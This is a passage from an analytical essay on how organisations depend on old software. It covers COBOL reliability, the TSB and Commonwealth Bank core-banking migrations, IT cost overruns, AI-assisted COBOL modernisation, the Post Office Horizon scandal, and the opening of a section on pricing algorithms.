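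The 803 hours come to about 89 per bank, or roughly half of one per cent of the time, even if every incident had stopped all of a bank's services. The average incident lasted about five hours. These averages don't show which failures fell on the days that matter most to customers, such as paydays. The total also leaves out a three-day failure at Barclays that began on a payday at the end of January 2025, in which more than half of the bank's online payments failed. Computer Weekly's *Big bank systems crashed for over 800 hours in last two years* traced that failure to a badly performing mainframe. The committee's totals do not separate old code from new, so they don't show whether COBOL makes banks less reliable.

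### The case for the old code

Many people who work with COBOL think its reputation is unfair. Thomas said one of his programs checks a monthly file of about 2.4 million government pensions in 11 minutes and had not failed in 20 years. Programmers have had decades to remove faults from such code. Stern once traced a series of crashes to a customer whose name contained a single quotation mark, which the program had mistaken for the end of the data. Any replacement would have to handle the same unusual cases.

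People have also blamed COBOL for failures in other parts of a system. When New Jersey's unemployment system struggled in the spring of 2020, the governor pointed to its 40-year-old software. Marianne Bellotti, a programmer who observed the system, told Thompson that a newer web application between the public and the mainframe had failed. At the federal tax agency, where she helped with a similar failure, the mainframe was responding within milliseconds.

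The historian Mar Hicks argues that governments neglected the upkeep of these systems and then blamed the language, COBOL. In the essay excerpted in Bunk's *Built to Last*, Hicks traces some of the contempt for COBOL to programmers who wanted to protect their professional standing, since code that a newcomer could read made its author look easy to replace. One retired programmer told Hicks that this readability made good COBOL excellent long-term infrastructure.

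*COBOLing Together UI Benefits* (Navarrete, 2026) supports part of this defence. It compares American states that still used COBOL to pay unemployment benefits with the 22 that had dropped it by 2020. Before the pandemic, the COBOL states had a smaller share of claims delayed by more than 70 days. Once claims surged and Congress changed the rules, that share rose by 2.1 percentage points more in the COBOL states than in the others, and card spending fell by 2.8 percentage points more.

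The spending result is open to doubt, because COBOL states leaned Democratic and were more cautious about Covid, which could have kept people out of shops anyway. Navarrete adjusted for this using the 2016 Republican vote, which may not capture the whole difference. The delays are better evidence, since caution about shopping does not directly delay a benefit claim. Navarrete treats COBOL as a sign that a state had not modernised, and accepts that the language can do anything a modern one can. This fits Hicks's view that the language was not at fault, but the delays also show that a system can run well for years and still cope badly with sudden change.

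### Which abilities the owners kept

Banks can still check much of what their software does without understanding the code. They balance their books every night, other banks keep their own records of payments between them, and customers notice missing money. A benefits agency can also compare a payment with the law, which partly specifies what the code should do. These checks are better at catching a missing payment than a slightly wrong rule. If a program rounded interest wrongly by less than a penny a night, probably only someone who knew the intended rule would notice.

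Owners' ability to change their software has suffered most, although how much this matters depends on their goals. A program that pays the same pensions every month may need few changes, but the New York Stock Exchange's owner rewrote a million lines of dependable COBOL partly because it could not change them fast enough. In California, the developer Dave Guarino wanted food stamp applicants to be able to tell officials when they were free to meet. The old system allowed only 40 characters and no hyphens. Its manager told him nothing could be done, and Thompson reports that the state could not afford the staff time to change it.

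As with Britain's one-off payment in 2022, old software kept Congress in 2020 from sending people money in the form it had first wanted. Many policymakers wanted unemployment benefits to replace a larger share of each person's wages, but the states' systems could not make that change quickly. Congress instead added a flat $600 a week, which left the typical recipient with more than their old wage. Navarrete's source for this is an adviser to the Speaker of the House, and some states that didn't use COBOL had the same problem.

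Stopping the software is rarely practical, because people can do only a small part of its work. Wisconsin rejected more than 250,000 unemployment claims in 2020, compared with 50,000 to 100,000 in earlier years, and staff had to deal with each one. The state increased the unit responsible from 16 people to 140. In June it was still processing claims from March. Hospitals often went back to paper during the 123 outages that affected NHS England in 2024. But DSIT found that many public systems had no adequate plan for an incident, and that organisations too rarely practised the plans they had.

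Replacement is possible but slow. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernising three of the ten critical systems on an earlier GAO list from June 2019.

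## What decides whether a bank can replace its core system?

Two banks that replaced their core systems had very different experiences. TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved to a new system over one weekend in April 2018 and did not get back to normal until 10 December. Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest financial institution, moved its accounts in stages over several years. It reported little disruption, though the project cost nearly twice its original budget.

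### TSB's weekend

TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in June 2014, but Lloyds kept running TSB's core system under contract. The main record of what followed is the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2022), which explains why it fined TSB. TSB could have stayed on the Lloyds system until July 2024. The system was stable and could support everything a large retail bank sells. TSB wanted to leave partly because it hoped to choose when to add new features and at what price. It also expected to save money and to free capital that a regulator made it hold against the risk of depending on another big bank.

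In December 2014 an outside adviser recommended a "carve-out", a copy of the Lloyds system that another firm would run for TSB. Three months later the Spanish bank Sabadell bid to take over TSB. Sabadell had already moved seven banks onto its own system, Proteo, and expected to save about £160 million a year by moving TSB too. It bought TSB in July 2015, and TSB dropped the carve-out in favour of Proteo.

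Sabadell's experience was less relevant than it looked. Its earlier migrations had used systems that already worked, or new ones that did much the same as the old ones. TSB needed a British version of Proteo that did not yet exist. Only 69 of the finished platform's 221 applications came from the Spanish original. Sabadell's IT subsidiary, SABIS, built the platform with 85 other suppliers, although it had never managed a large number of British subcontractors. TSB did not fully and formally assess at the start whether SABIS could do the job.

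TSB planned backwards from a deadline at the end of 2017. When its board received the plan in March 2016, the bank was three months late in working out what it needed the system to do. In September 2017 it accepted that it would miss the deadline and began a new plan. Nine days later, before finishing that plan, it announced that it would move to the new system in the first quarter of 2018.

Consultants had meanwhile measured how fast TSB was completing its acceptance tests, in which a bank's staff check that a system does what the business needs. They projected that the full set would take until May 2018 and a reduced set of 38,848 tests until the end of February. TSB's new plan contained slightly more tests than the reduced set but allowed only until the end of December for nearly all of them. TSB fell behind almost at once. It moved to the new system in April by postponing some functions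 and arranging for staff to do others by hand, and it finished testing only the day before it decided to go ahead.

TSB had also given up a way of checking what SABIS had built. It agreed to accept records of how SABIS had configured the system instead of design documents, but these records could not be used to check whether the system matched its design. In February 2018 TSB decided that it did not need all of the records, which left testing as the main safeguard. Around the end of that month, someone outside the proper committee cut back a test of online banking with both data centres in use at once. TSB had considered the risk that the test might disrupt live services, but not the risk of leaving it out. The FCA concluded that the test would probably have found a fault that later kept customers out of online banking.

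The data moved successfully, but problems began when customers tried to use it. On Monday 23 April only about a tenth of attempts to log in to internet banking succeeded, and 59 per cent of payments attempted there failed. TSB had planned for up to 50 per cent more calls than usual, but when customers telephoned, a configuration fault left it with only about a quarter of its intended line capacity. Callers who reached the automated system waited about 90 minutes, and 70 per cent of them gave up. Many went to branches, where card readers and printers were also failing. The telephone and branch services relied on the same new platform as internet banking, so all three failed together.

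TSB couldn't go back to the old system. It had given up its right to a carve-out when it told Lloyds that it would migrate, and after the move there was very little time to stop the shutdown of the Lloyds system. In December 2015 the board had recorded in its minutes that a stalled migration must not leave the bank "without an IT infrastructure", but TSB was less prepared for a migration that went ahead and then failed. Its written instructions for handling incidents covered only the first 48 hours.

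By April 2019 TSB had received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress. The FCA fined it £29.75 million, after a 30 per cent discount for settling. TSB had also commissioned a review from the law firm Slaughter and May (2019), which announced the review on 19 November 2019. TSB rejected its findings in several key respects, and the FCA made only limited use of it. The FCA's notice is therefore the better guide to what is agreed, although it was written to justify a fine and so concentrates on mistakes.

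### Commonwealth Bank's stages

On 28 April 2008, Commonwealth Bank announced that it would replace systems that had supported it for more than 45 years (Commonwealth Bank, 2008). It had already spent two years on research and preparation. It chose software from the German company SAP, appointed Accenture to help install it, and forecast a cost of about A$580 million over four years. To reduce the risk, it planned to move in stages and keep its existing internet systems and the program branch staff used to look up customers.

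Commonwealth Bank's *Core Banking Modernisation* (2011) reports that the bank started its new platform with a new product, a savings account for first-time home buyers. A fault at that stage would have affected few people. The bank then moved 53 million customer records, more than a million term deposits, and 10 million everyday savings and transaction accounts. Before moving accounts, it tidied up more than 500,000 of them, and it cut its range of retail products from 16 to nine, which presumably left fewer old rules to reproduce. It still described the old systems, with their undocumented applications, as its "biggest issue".

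Published accounts disagree about how much the project cost and how long it took. Finextra's *CBA extends core banking deadline by one year as costs skyrocket* reports that Commonwealth Bank added A$150 million in 2009 to include its subsidiaries Auckland Savings Bank and Bankwest. In February 2011, the bank put the total at about A$1.1 billion in its *Media Presentation for the half year ended 31 December 2010* and blamed extra functions and complexity. Its chief executive, Ian Narev, gave the same figure after the work ended, in Banking Day's *CBA on the IT edge*.

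Commonwealth Bank (2013) said it completed a "six-year implementation" in the financial year that ended in June 2013. June 2013 was just over five years after the announcement, so the six years must include the feasibility work that began in 2007. The sources differ slightly on the last year's spending. Banking Day gives A$192 million, while Commonwealth Bank's *Profit Announcement* (2013) gives A$200 million, which is the preferable figure.

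The programme therefore cost about 90 per cent more than its first budget, or about 50 per cent more than the enlarged budget of 2009. The lower figure may understate the overrun, because by February 2011 the bank had put off the work on the two subsidiaries until 2013 or later, and its highlights for the final year don't mention them.

A bank that replaces its system in stages can stop early and still keep some of the benefits. Yearly figures show that the bank spent A$568 million in the last two financial years of the project, so it must have spent roughly A$530 million by June 2011. That was nearly the whole original budget, and it had not finished moving business accounts and loans. But 10 million retail accounts were already on the new system. Had the bank stopped then, it would have had to keep running two systems, but its retail customers would have kept the improvements. By contrast,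 when TSB reached its original migration date in November 2017, most of its bank still ran on the Lloyds system.

### What differed

Both projects ran late, TSB's by about five months and Commonwealth Bank's by about a year, so lateness can't explain the different results. Commonwealth Bank responded by spending more time and money, while TSB overlapped its tests, reduced some of them and postponed functions. The pressure on TSB came from its new parent's plans and its own public promises, not from its contract with Lloyds, which still had years to run when TSB set its first date.

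TSB also had little leverage over its supplier, SABIS. Sabadell owned both companies and had bought TSB partly for the savings it expected from this migration, so TSB presumably could not have switched suppliers without a quarrel with its parent. Shortly before the move, SABIS gave TSB a letter about the system's readiness that the FCA described as partly a statement of "good intention or expectation", and TSB did not ask for an updated one.

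Commonwealth Bank's next migration complicates the lesson that a bank should move in stages. In September 2025 (Commonwealth Bank, *Opening remarks*, 2025), the bank moved its core system from its own computers to Amazon's cloud service. The bank's *Align, focus and believe* (2026) describes a single final switch, much like TSB's. The system supported 16 million accounts and handled 40 per cent of payments in the Australian economy. The bank had allowed itself eight hours, where organisations of similar size had needed more than 30, and it was fully offline for only three.

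Several things made that switch easier than TSB's. According to iTnews' *CBA modernises its banking core*, the bank was moving to a newer version of the SAP software it already used, so it knew what the system was supposed to do. It had planned three dress rehearsals and held five, and 54 crews took part in the testing. It had also built a fallback layer that let customers keep using the mobile app while the core was down.

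TSB moved its mobile app, cash machines and fast payments before the main migration, and tested the new platform with staff. These early services were technically simpler than the rest and involved fewer suppliers, a limitation that TSB's audit of them did not make clear. TSB moved the rest together because a staged move between two providers would have been harder and more expensive, customers might have lost the single view of their accounts, and it believed that Lloyds opposed a staged move.

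A bank probably needs to see the whole new system work under realistic conditions while it can still return to the old one. It can do this by moving customers in small stages, so that each stage exposes only some of them, or by running full rehearsals. TSB had done too little of either by the time it could no longer go back to its old system.

Three migrations at two banks cannot establish this as a rule. The banks differed in size, country, ownership and software, and both are well known because of how their projects turned out. The evidence also differs in quality, since a regulator with legal powers examined TSB's board papers, while most of what is known about Commonwealth Bank comes from presentations meant to impress investors and customers. A similar investigation of Commonwealth Bank might find skipped tests that happened to do no harm.

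### How large overruns get

Larger samples can at least show how unusual these costs were. In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (2011), Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier of Oxford University compared the budgets and results of 1,471 IT projects. The average cost overrun was 27 per cent, but about one in six projects went over budget by an average of 200 per cent and took almost 70 per cent longer than planned. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner reported an average IT cost overrun of 73 per cent. Among the 18 per cent of projects that went at least 50 per cent over budget, the average overrun was 447 per cent.

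Most projects did much better than the averages suggest. If 18 per cent of projects overran by 447 per cent, they alone add about 80 points (0.18 × 447) to the average overrun. Since that average was only 73 per cent, the other 82 per cent of projects must have come in about 9 per cent under budget on average. The 2011 figures imply much the same. A manager who has run several ordinary projects may therefore have good reason to be confident and still have no idea how bad the next one could be.

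Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues studied 5,392 projects in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) and found that cost overruns follow a power law, meaning the chance of exceeding some size *x* falls in proportion to *x*^(−α). If α were 1.5, for example, an overrun at least four times as large would be one-eighth as likely. On a bell curve centred on the budget, a project is about 5,000 times less likely to be at least four standard deviations over than at least one. Managers who expect a bell curve will treat very large overruns as practically impossible, even though they happen every few years.

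They suggested that the links between parts of a system are the cause. A problem in one component forces changes in the components that depend on it, and those changes force more. This describes TSB's difficulties well, since missing functions delayed its tests and late requirements threatened work already under way. It also suggests that splitting a project into stages helps only if the stages have few links between them.

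Commonwealth Bank's successful programme exceeded the 2023 book's 50 per cent threshold for an extreme cost overrun, at least before adjusting for inflation. A bank with large profits and customers who like the result can survive an overrun of that size. At the book's average overrun, the 300 million replacement in the earlier example would cost 519 million and take 26 years to pay back, which helps explain the manager's reluctance. But these samples cover many kinds of IT projects, and those in the 2011 study were mostly American and mostly public-sector, so it is less certain how often core banking projects overrun this much.

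### What AI changes

Part of the cost of replacing old code is finding out what it does, and AI has made this much cheaper. On 23 February 2026 the AI company Anthropic said that exploration and analysis took up most of the effort of modernising COBOL, and that its programming tool, Claude Code, could automate them. heise online's *AI to help modernize COBOL systems* reports Anthropic's claim that modernisation could now take quarters instead of years. OpenAI's Codex can do similar work. IBM, which makes the mainframes that run much of this code, has since 2023 sold an AI tool that explains COBOL and translates it into Java.

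IBM's shares fell 13.2 per cent that day, their largest daily fall since October 2000, according to Reuters' *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000* (2026). Investors evidently thought that customers would find it easier to leave. But the shares had lost more than 26 per cent that month, so they must have fallen by about 15 per cent before the announcement, when investors already had other worries. A share price is in any case a forecast, and Anthropic was describing its own product. Comparing the cost, time and number of errors in completed bank migrations with and without such tools would settle the matter.

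Faster reading may not shorten a project as much as it seems. If analysis takes 60 per cent of a five-year project and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of the original time, or about two years and four months. Even instant analysis would leave two years. Commonwealth Bank already knew the software it was moving to the cloud, but the migration still took 18 months, after an evaluation lasting several years.

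AI is best suited to reading code. A model can trace which programs use a variable, list the rules that apply to an overdraft, and write a manual for a 1975 system that never had one. It can cover the whole system, including the links between routines. But it can't recover a reason that nobody recorded. The code may show that a fee does not apply to accounts from a certain branch, but perhaps only a retired manager knows whether the exemption came from a legal settlement or a mistake.

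Translating the code into a newer language is mostly mechanical, but some details are easy to get wrong. When COBOL puts a result into a field with two decimal places, it drops the remaining digits unless the programmer has written ROUNDED. Nightly interest of £1.0959 becomes £1.09. If the translated code rounded to the nearest penny, the bank would pay £1.10, which is £3.65 more per account each year, or £3.65 million across a million accounts. A careful translator, human or AI, will preserve the old behaviour. But a line-by-line translation also preserves the old structure, so the code is still tangled in the new language. Programmers call Java that still reads like COBOL "Jobol".

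The bank must also show that the new system behaves like the old one, usually by running the same transactions through both and comparing the results. If the systems disagree about one account in a million, the chance that a random sample of *n* accounts includes none of the affected ones is (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, which is 37 per cent for a million accounts and 5 per cent for three million. A large bank can compare every account, but the comparison can still miss rules that apply only at the end of a tax year or when a customer dies. AI can help by reading the code for rare conditions and writing tests for them. It can also help to prove mathematically that the two programs agree in every case.

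Neither method would have prevented the failure of TSB's new platform. Configuration, capacity and coding faults caused it, and several of them appeared only when large numbers of people used the platform at once. A program can calculate every balance correctly and still leave customers unable to log in. Banks also replace systems to change how they behave. Commonwealth Bank wanted payments to appear immediately instead of overnight. For a change like that, the old program can't supply the right answer, so the bank needs a specification and people who can decide what belongs in it.

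Moving the data is a separate job. Staff must match each field in the old system to one in the new, correct records that don't fit, and load everything within a few hours. AI can suggest matches and find suspicious records, but the bank still has to decide which of two conflicting addresses is right. TSB did this part of its migration well, after repeated trial runs.

AI might also have helped TSB by comparing SABIS's configuration with TSB's requirements, if SABIS had handed over the files. This would have restored the check that TSB had given up. AI could also have repaired faults faster, and slow repairs were one reason the acceptance tests fell behind. But TSB already had consultants who told it how long testing would take, and it chose a date that their figures did not support.

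### Who understands the system afterwards?

Replacing a core system does not end a bank's dependence on suppliers. TSB left Lloyds and came to depend on SABIS. Commonwealth Bank told investors in 2011 that its new platform was a strategic asset, and its first test of such an asset was "Is it something you own/control?" Fourteen years later it was still using SAP's software, in a newer version running on Amazon's computers. The bank had gained a great deal of freedom to change its products but not much freedom to leave SAP, though it may never have wanted to leave.

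AI tools could have a similar effect. If a bank uses a model to explain the code, translate it and make every later change, its staff may understand the system no better than before. In Naur's terms, they still lack a theory of the program, even if they can get a good answer to any question they think to ask. A model that has processed all the code may well find the kind of existing facility that Naur's group B overlooked, but the bank then relies on the model's supplier, which can raise its prices or withdraw the model.

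That dependence is probably easier to escape than the old one. Several companies sell models that can read COBOL, so a bank can use a second model to check the first and can change supplier without moving any accounts. To keep these options, it needs to retain the results of the work, above all a specification its own staff have read and tests that run without the supplier's help. If the same model writes both the new code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both, and the tests may not catch it.

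Staff could also use the tools to learn the system, by questioning a model about each program as it translates the code. They would learn much as the Canadian programmers did before the year 2000, only faster, though a deadline like TSB's would leave them no time for it. A bank could test how much they had learned by asking them to plan one difficult change without the tool and comparing their plan with the model's.

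## Why could the Post Office neither check Horizon nor leave it?

TSB and Commonwealth Bank eventually left their old systems. The Post Office, which the British government owns, has been trying to leave Horizon since 2021 and still uses it. For most of the two decades before that, it maintained that Horizon's figures were sound. It used those figures to demand money from subpostmasters, the mostly self-employed people who run its branches, and to prosecute hundreds of them.

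### How a software error becomes missing cash

The High Court judge Peter Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”*, described Horizon as both a till and an accounting system. It handles stamps, pensions, bill payments, bank withdrawals and road tax for hundreds of client organisations. Some of these services need their own code, which is one reason the system became so complicated. Another is that its designers first planned it for paying welfare benefits, in a joint project that the benefits department later left.

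Horizon also keeps each branch's accounts, which the branch closes every four or five weeks. The software takes the cash the branch held at the start of the period, adds what came in and subtracts what went out. The subpostmaster then counts the cash and compares the two figures. If a branch began with £20,000, took £60,000 from customers, paid out £50,000 and received a delivery of £10,000, it should have £40,000. If the subpostmaster counts £38,000, the branch is £2,000 short.

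Somebody may have stolen the £2,000 or handed a customer too much. Alternatively, no money may be missing and one of Horizon's figures may be wrong. Counting the cash again can't show which of these happened.

Some transactions left an independent record. For example, branches sent the paper giros they had cashed to Girobank, which compared them with the amounts on Horizon. For much else, the fullest record was in Horizon. Fujitsu, not the Post Office, ran Horizon and held the audit data, the central record of what branches had entered. The Post Office had to request extracts, and Fujitsu could charge for them. Subpostmasters had to rely on the reports available in their branches.

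### One wrong sign

A fault from 2003 shows how a false shortfall could arise. A branch can divide its cash and stock into separate stock units. A subpostmaster received £13,910 in cash and mistakenly recorded the delivery in unit Y instead of unit I, so he entered a reversal in Horizon.

The reversal should have subtracted £13,910 from £13,910, leaving zero. Horizon added the amount instead, so unit Y now showed a discrepancy of £13,910 + £13,910 = £27,820. The subpostmaster phoned the helpline and tried again, but he got an error message indicating that the first reversal had succeeded.

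Fujitsu at first blamed the subpostmaster in its fault record. But Fujitsu had introduced the error itself that April, while repairing a different fault, and had missed it in regression testing, which repeats old tests to see whether a change has broken something. It sent a correction to 2,178 branches within 15 days and believed that all branches had it by early June. Fraser saw no evidence that any branch's accounts stayed wrong.

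The Post Office's expert witness, Robert Worden, regarded such errors as "transient" because somebody later corrected them. The judge rejected this. Post Office staff, not Horizon, made the corrections, and Worden would have called an error transient even if it lasted several months. Staff also had to recognise that the software was at fault, which was relatively easy here because the false figure was exactly twice an amount the subpostmaster had just entered.

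Other errors left less obvious traces. In November 1999 the branch in Dungannon, Northern Ireland, found a £43,000 discrepancy because a Horizon report had left out some of its transactions. A Fujitsu technician noted that "the system has not been detecting this". Running the report again would probably have produced the right figure, and the Post Office agreed to remove the discrepancy. But a subpostmaster who trusted such a report and paid in the difference would have lost their own money.

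### What the High Court found

More than 500 subpostmasters sued the Post Office, and Fraser ruled on Horizon's reliability in December 2019. The two sides' experts had agreed that between 12 and 29 bugs had probably caused lasting errors in branch accounts, although the subpostmasters' expert, Jason Coyne, later wanted to lower the upper figure. Fraser's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) also has 29 entries, but not the same 29. Fifteen concern the original Horizon, 12 concern the online version that replaced it in 2010, and two concern both. At least five had no effect on branch accounts. Of those that did, one affected branches from 2000 to 2010, and a group of others affected them from 2010 to 2018.

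The judge found the original Horizon "not remotely robust", as quoted in *The Fujitsu Post Office Contract*, a history of the affair by the procurement data company Stotles. He thought the first online version slightly better, but not good enough to justify the Post Office's confidence in it. He found the version in use since 2017 far more robust than either.

To judge whether a shortfall came from Horizon or from theft, the Post Office needed to know how often Horizon erred compared with how often subpostmasters stole. It had argued that Horizon was robust and therefore extremely unlikely to have caused the shortfalls, but even rare errors can cause as many shortfalls as theft if theft is also rare. Suppose, to use invented figures, that Horizon produced a false shortfall in one set of branch accounts in 10,000. The Post Office's present 11,500 branches, closing their accounts 12 times a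 year, would see about 14 false shortfalls a year. If dishonest subpostmasters caused another 14, an unexplained shortfall would be as likely to come from Horizon as from theft, even though Horizon got 99.99 per cent of the accounts right.

The two sides also disputed whether Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely. If they could, a branch's accounts were not purely a record of what the subpostmaster had done. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified that he had inserted transactions into the original Horizon without the subpostmaster's knowledge. Fujitsu's witnesses said this was impossible, but shortly before the trial they accepted that Roll was right.

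Worden had sided with Fujitsu's first account, and he kept his opinion after Fujitsu's witnesses changed that account. He also relied heavily on information from Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer who did not give evidence and whom Worden did not list as a source. The independent opinion the Post Office paid for therefore depended partly on what Fujitsu told Worden about its own software.

### Unable or unwilling?

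Horizon was hard for the Post Office to check because another company ran the system, stored the transactions and kept the fault records. That company's witnesses also gave the High Court a wrong answer about remote access, so the Post Office plausibly got wrong answers at times too.

But Coyne showed that an outsider could find the faults. He and his team examined about 7,500 of Fujitsu's fault records and notes on known errors, almost ten times as many as Worden did. In one record, a technician had written that a problem "caused a loss at the branch for which they should not be liable". Coyne needed a lawsuit to get these documents. The Post Office could have pressed for them much earlier, when it was paying Fujitsu tens of millions of pounds a year.

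The Post Office also had warnings of its own. Its staff issued corrections for losses that bugs had caused, so some must have known that Horizon could show a false shortfall. According to Stotles, a review by the accountancy firm Deloitte found in 2014 that remote alteration was possible. The Post Office commissioned further work in 2016 and then dropped it. During the 2019 trial, it tried to have the judge removed and the hearing stopped.

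Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, reached a similar conclusion in the first volume of his report, published in July 2025. He found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could make errors, but that the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". He also found that the online version had produced illusory losses, and that employees of both Fujitsu and the Post Office knew this.

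That volume was mainly about the harm to subpostmasters and their compensation, and Williams deferred the detailed question of who was to blame. The Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026), first published in March 2026 and last updated in October, reports the government's progress on his recommendations. Criminal responsibility is also unsettled. On 30 November 2026 police said they were focusing on 15 suspects, according to headlines collected in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*.

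In the 1990s some branches used Capture, accounting software that the Post Office had developed itself. Its history offers a partial test of how much Fujitsu's role in Horizon mattered. By November 2026 three convictions linked to Capture had gone to the appeal court. *Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026) reports that the government has also announced an investigation into software that branches used before Horizon. If the courts find that the Post Office prosecuted people over false shortfalls in its own program, its dependence on Fujitsu cannot fully explain what it did with Horizon.

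The Post Office also had little financial reason to look for errors. Its contracts allowed it to recover many shortfalls from subpostmasters, so a false shortfall could bring money in. A bank, by contrast, has to return money it wrongly takes from a customer when the customer complains. Subpostmasters were best placed to notice errors, but the Post Office treated them as suspects. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, it had overestimated α, the chance that Horizon's answer was good, and dismissed the evidence that would have corrected the estimate.

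The law made this easier, because since about the time Horizon arrived, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise. Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026* names the rules on computer evidence as one cause of the wrongful convictions. A defendant needed evidence of a fault to challenge the presumption, and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

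In Horizon's first years, the Post Office may have been unable to check much of what Fujitsu told it. By 2014 it was probably unwilling rather than unable, because it had already paid for an outside review and received an unwelcome answer. Some managers may still have sincerely believed that Horizon was reliable and that complaints came from people with something to hide.

Not checking Horizon eventually cost the Post Office more than even a very expensive programme of checks would have. Lloyd reports that by October 2026 subpostmasters had received more than £1.7 billion in redress, with 87 per cent of claims settled.

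### Trying to leave

According to the Post Office's procurement notice *IT services* (2021), Fujitsu's contract was due to end in March 2024, with an option for one more year. The Post Office used the option, then extended the contract to March 2026 and later to March 2027.

The Post Office had meanwhile tried to move Horizon from Fujitsu's data centres to Amazon's cloud service, but the move failed, according to The Stack, a technology news site. It also tried to build its own replacement, New Branch IT, but costs rose, the project fell behind and reviewers labelled it "unachievable". In 2025 the Post Office abandoned the project and looked for outside suppliers, according to TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system*. Computer Weekly reports that insiders had argued for an off-the-shelf system from the start.

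The Post Office also seems to have been slow to prepare for leaving. In November 2023 it formally asked Fujitsu to extend the contract beyond March 2025. Dan Walton, who managed Fujitsu's Post Office account, acknowledged the request in *Email regarding POL's request to extend use of Horizon services*. In the summer of 2024, Walton complained of "limited formal engagement" with planning the exit and asked the Post Office to appoint an exit manager. Fujitsu had an obvious interest in recording that the delay was not its fault. But Walton would probably have known if there was already an exit manager, so the Post Office seems not to have appointed one after three years of planning to leave.

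In November 2025, when the Post Office announced the extension to March 2027, it said that a change of contractor "cannot be made for technical reasons". It described Horizon as five systems in one, for financial services, banking, government services, mails and retail. The code is written in outdated versions of programming languages, and the system has a "monolithic architecture", meaning its parts are hard to separate. If the five systems had been separate, the Post Office could have replaced them one at a time.

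The Post Office had also left itself little time. The existing contract ran out in March 2026, but the Post Office began looking for a new company to run Horizon only in the summer of 2025 and did not expect to sign with one until the summer of 2026. By November 2025, no new company could have been ready in time.

The contract was originally worth about £847 million. With this extension it reached £2.479 billion, almost three times as much, though the total may include adjustments for inflation over more than 25 years. Procurement rules limit an extension of this kind to half of the contract's original value. This one cost £41 million, or 4.8 per cent of it, well within the limit. But the limit applies to each change separately, so an owner can triple a contract's value without exceeding it.

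The £41 million also helps explain why the Post Office kept extending the Horizon contract. The tender for Horizon's replacement was worth £410 million before tax (£492 million with tax), enough to pay for ten more years of Horizon at £41 million a year. This comparison makes the replacement look too expensive, because the £410 million also covers running Horizon during the change and may have to last until 2033. But a manager balancing a single year's budget would have found another extension much easier to afford.

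### Who runs Horizon now?

In early December 2026 Fujitsu was still supporting Horizon. Accenture had signed a contract in June to take over its operation, and the Post Office said Fujitsu would stay until the two sides agreed on an exit date. In November the Post Office announced that they had agreed on a handover in the summer of 2027. Fujitsu's current contract extension ends on 31 March, so it will presumably need another. The Mirror described Fujitsu in a 10 November headline, listed on NewsNow, as "in line for another £24.8m".

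Accenture is also building the central part of the new system, and OneView Commerce, an American retail software company, will supply the tills. The Post Office chose OneView in May 2026 but had delayed signing the contract three times by the end of June, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* (2026). OneView Commerce (2026) announced the award on 24 August.

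A third supplier, Escher, will provide software for setting up new kinds of transaction. In the Post Office's *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme*, Escher's chief executive promised that Post Office staff would be able to design, test and release these themselves. If that proves true, the Post Office will regain some ability to change its own system. But Escher was also involved with the original Horizon, and in 2005 it was helping Fujitsu to investigate a fault in it.

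The plan avoids some of the risks that TSB took. Accenture will learn to run the old system before the new one replaces it, and the Post Office intends to introduce the new tills in phases. In its tender, *Horizon Replacement Services*, the Post Office asked for an off-the-shelf till system with as little custom code as possible. That should make the tills easier to replace later, because other organisations will use much the same product. The Post Office has not yet given dates for the new tills, but Computer Weekly reported that Horizon might remain in use until 2033.

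Leaving Fujitsu will not end the Post Office's dependence on a supplier. In February 2026 it gave Accenture another contract, without a competition, to run its back-office systems from April 2026 to June 2029. The contract is worth £54m (The Stack, *Accenture wins competition-free £54m from Post Office*). The Post Office justified the award by saying that only Accenture could prepare these systems for a new supplier while keeping them running safely. It had defended its extensions with Fujitsu in much the same way. Unlike those extensions, this contract is supposed to pay for the preparation that would let another supplier bid next time.

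### Was Horizon ever superior software?

One could object that Horizon does not belong in a comparison of superior systems, since a judge called it "not remotely robust". Computer Weekly's *Fujitsu's roots in government go too deep* reports that it had technical problems before its launch and that the government went ahead under pressure.

The objection is fair about accuracy. Horizon was faster than paper, but nobody seems to have measured whether its accounts contained fewer errors than paper accounts. The case is therefore poor evidence that excellent software erodes control. It does show that an owner can become stuck with mediocre software if it does enough different jobs and another company holds the knowledge needed to run it.

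A more accurate Horizon would have harmed fewer people, but it might have been harder to challenge. If it produced one false shortfall in a million sets of accounts instead of one in 10,000, the present branches would see one between them about every seven years. There would be no group of 500 subpostmasters to compare experiences and share the cost of a lawsuit. A single subpostmaster would have to persuade the Post Office that a system with an almost perfect record had made a mistake, and the Post Office would have better grounds for doubting her than it ever had in reality.

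## Who sets the price when an algorithm recommends it?

Horizon's figure for how much cash a branch should hold was either right or wrong. A pricing algorithm's recommendation is harder to judge, because nobody learns what the best price was, even afterwards. But the owner can usually reject the recommendation, so pricing is a good test of how much control owners keep by being able to override software.

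### From forecast to price

A pricing algorithm first forecasts how much customers will buy at each possible price. It then picks the price that best serves the owner's goal, usually profit, within limits that somebody has set. Finally, it either publishes that price or recommends it to a manager.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a hotel spends £20 on each occupied room and its software makes this forecast for one night:

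| Price | Rooms booked | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| £100 | 40 | £3,200 |
| £120 | 34 | £3,400 |
| £140 | 27 | £3,240 |
| £160 | 21 | £2,940 |

Suppose the best price for a hotel room is £120. If the hotel charged £100 yesterday and limits changes to 10 per cent a day, the software will choose £110. Whoever sets the limits therefore also influences the price.

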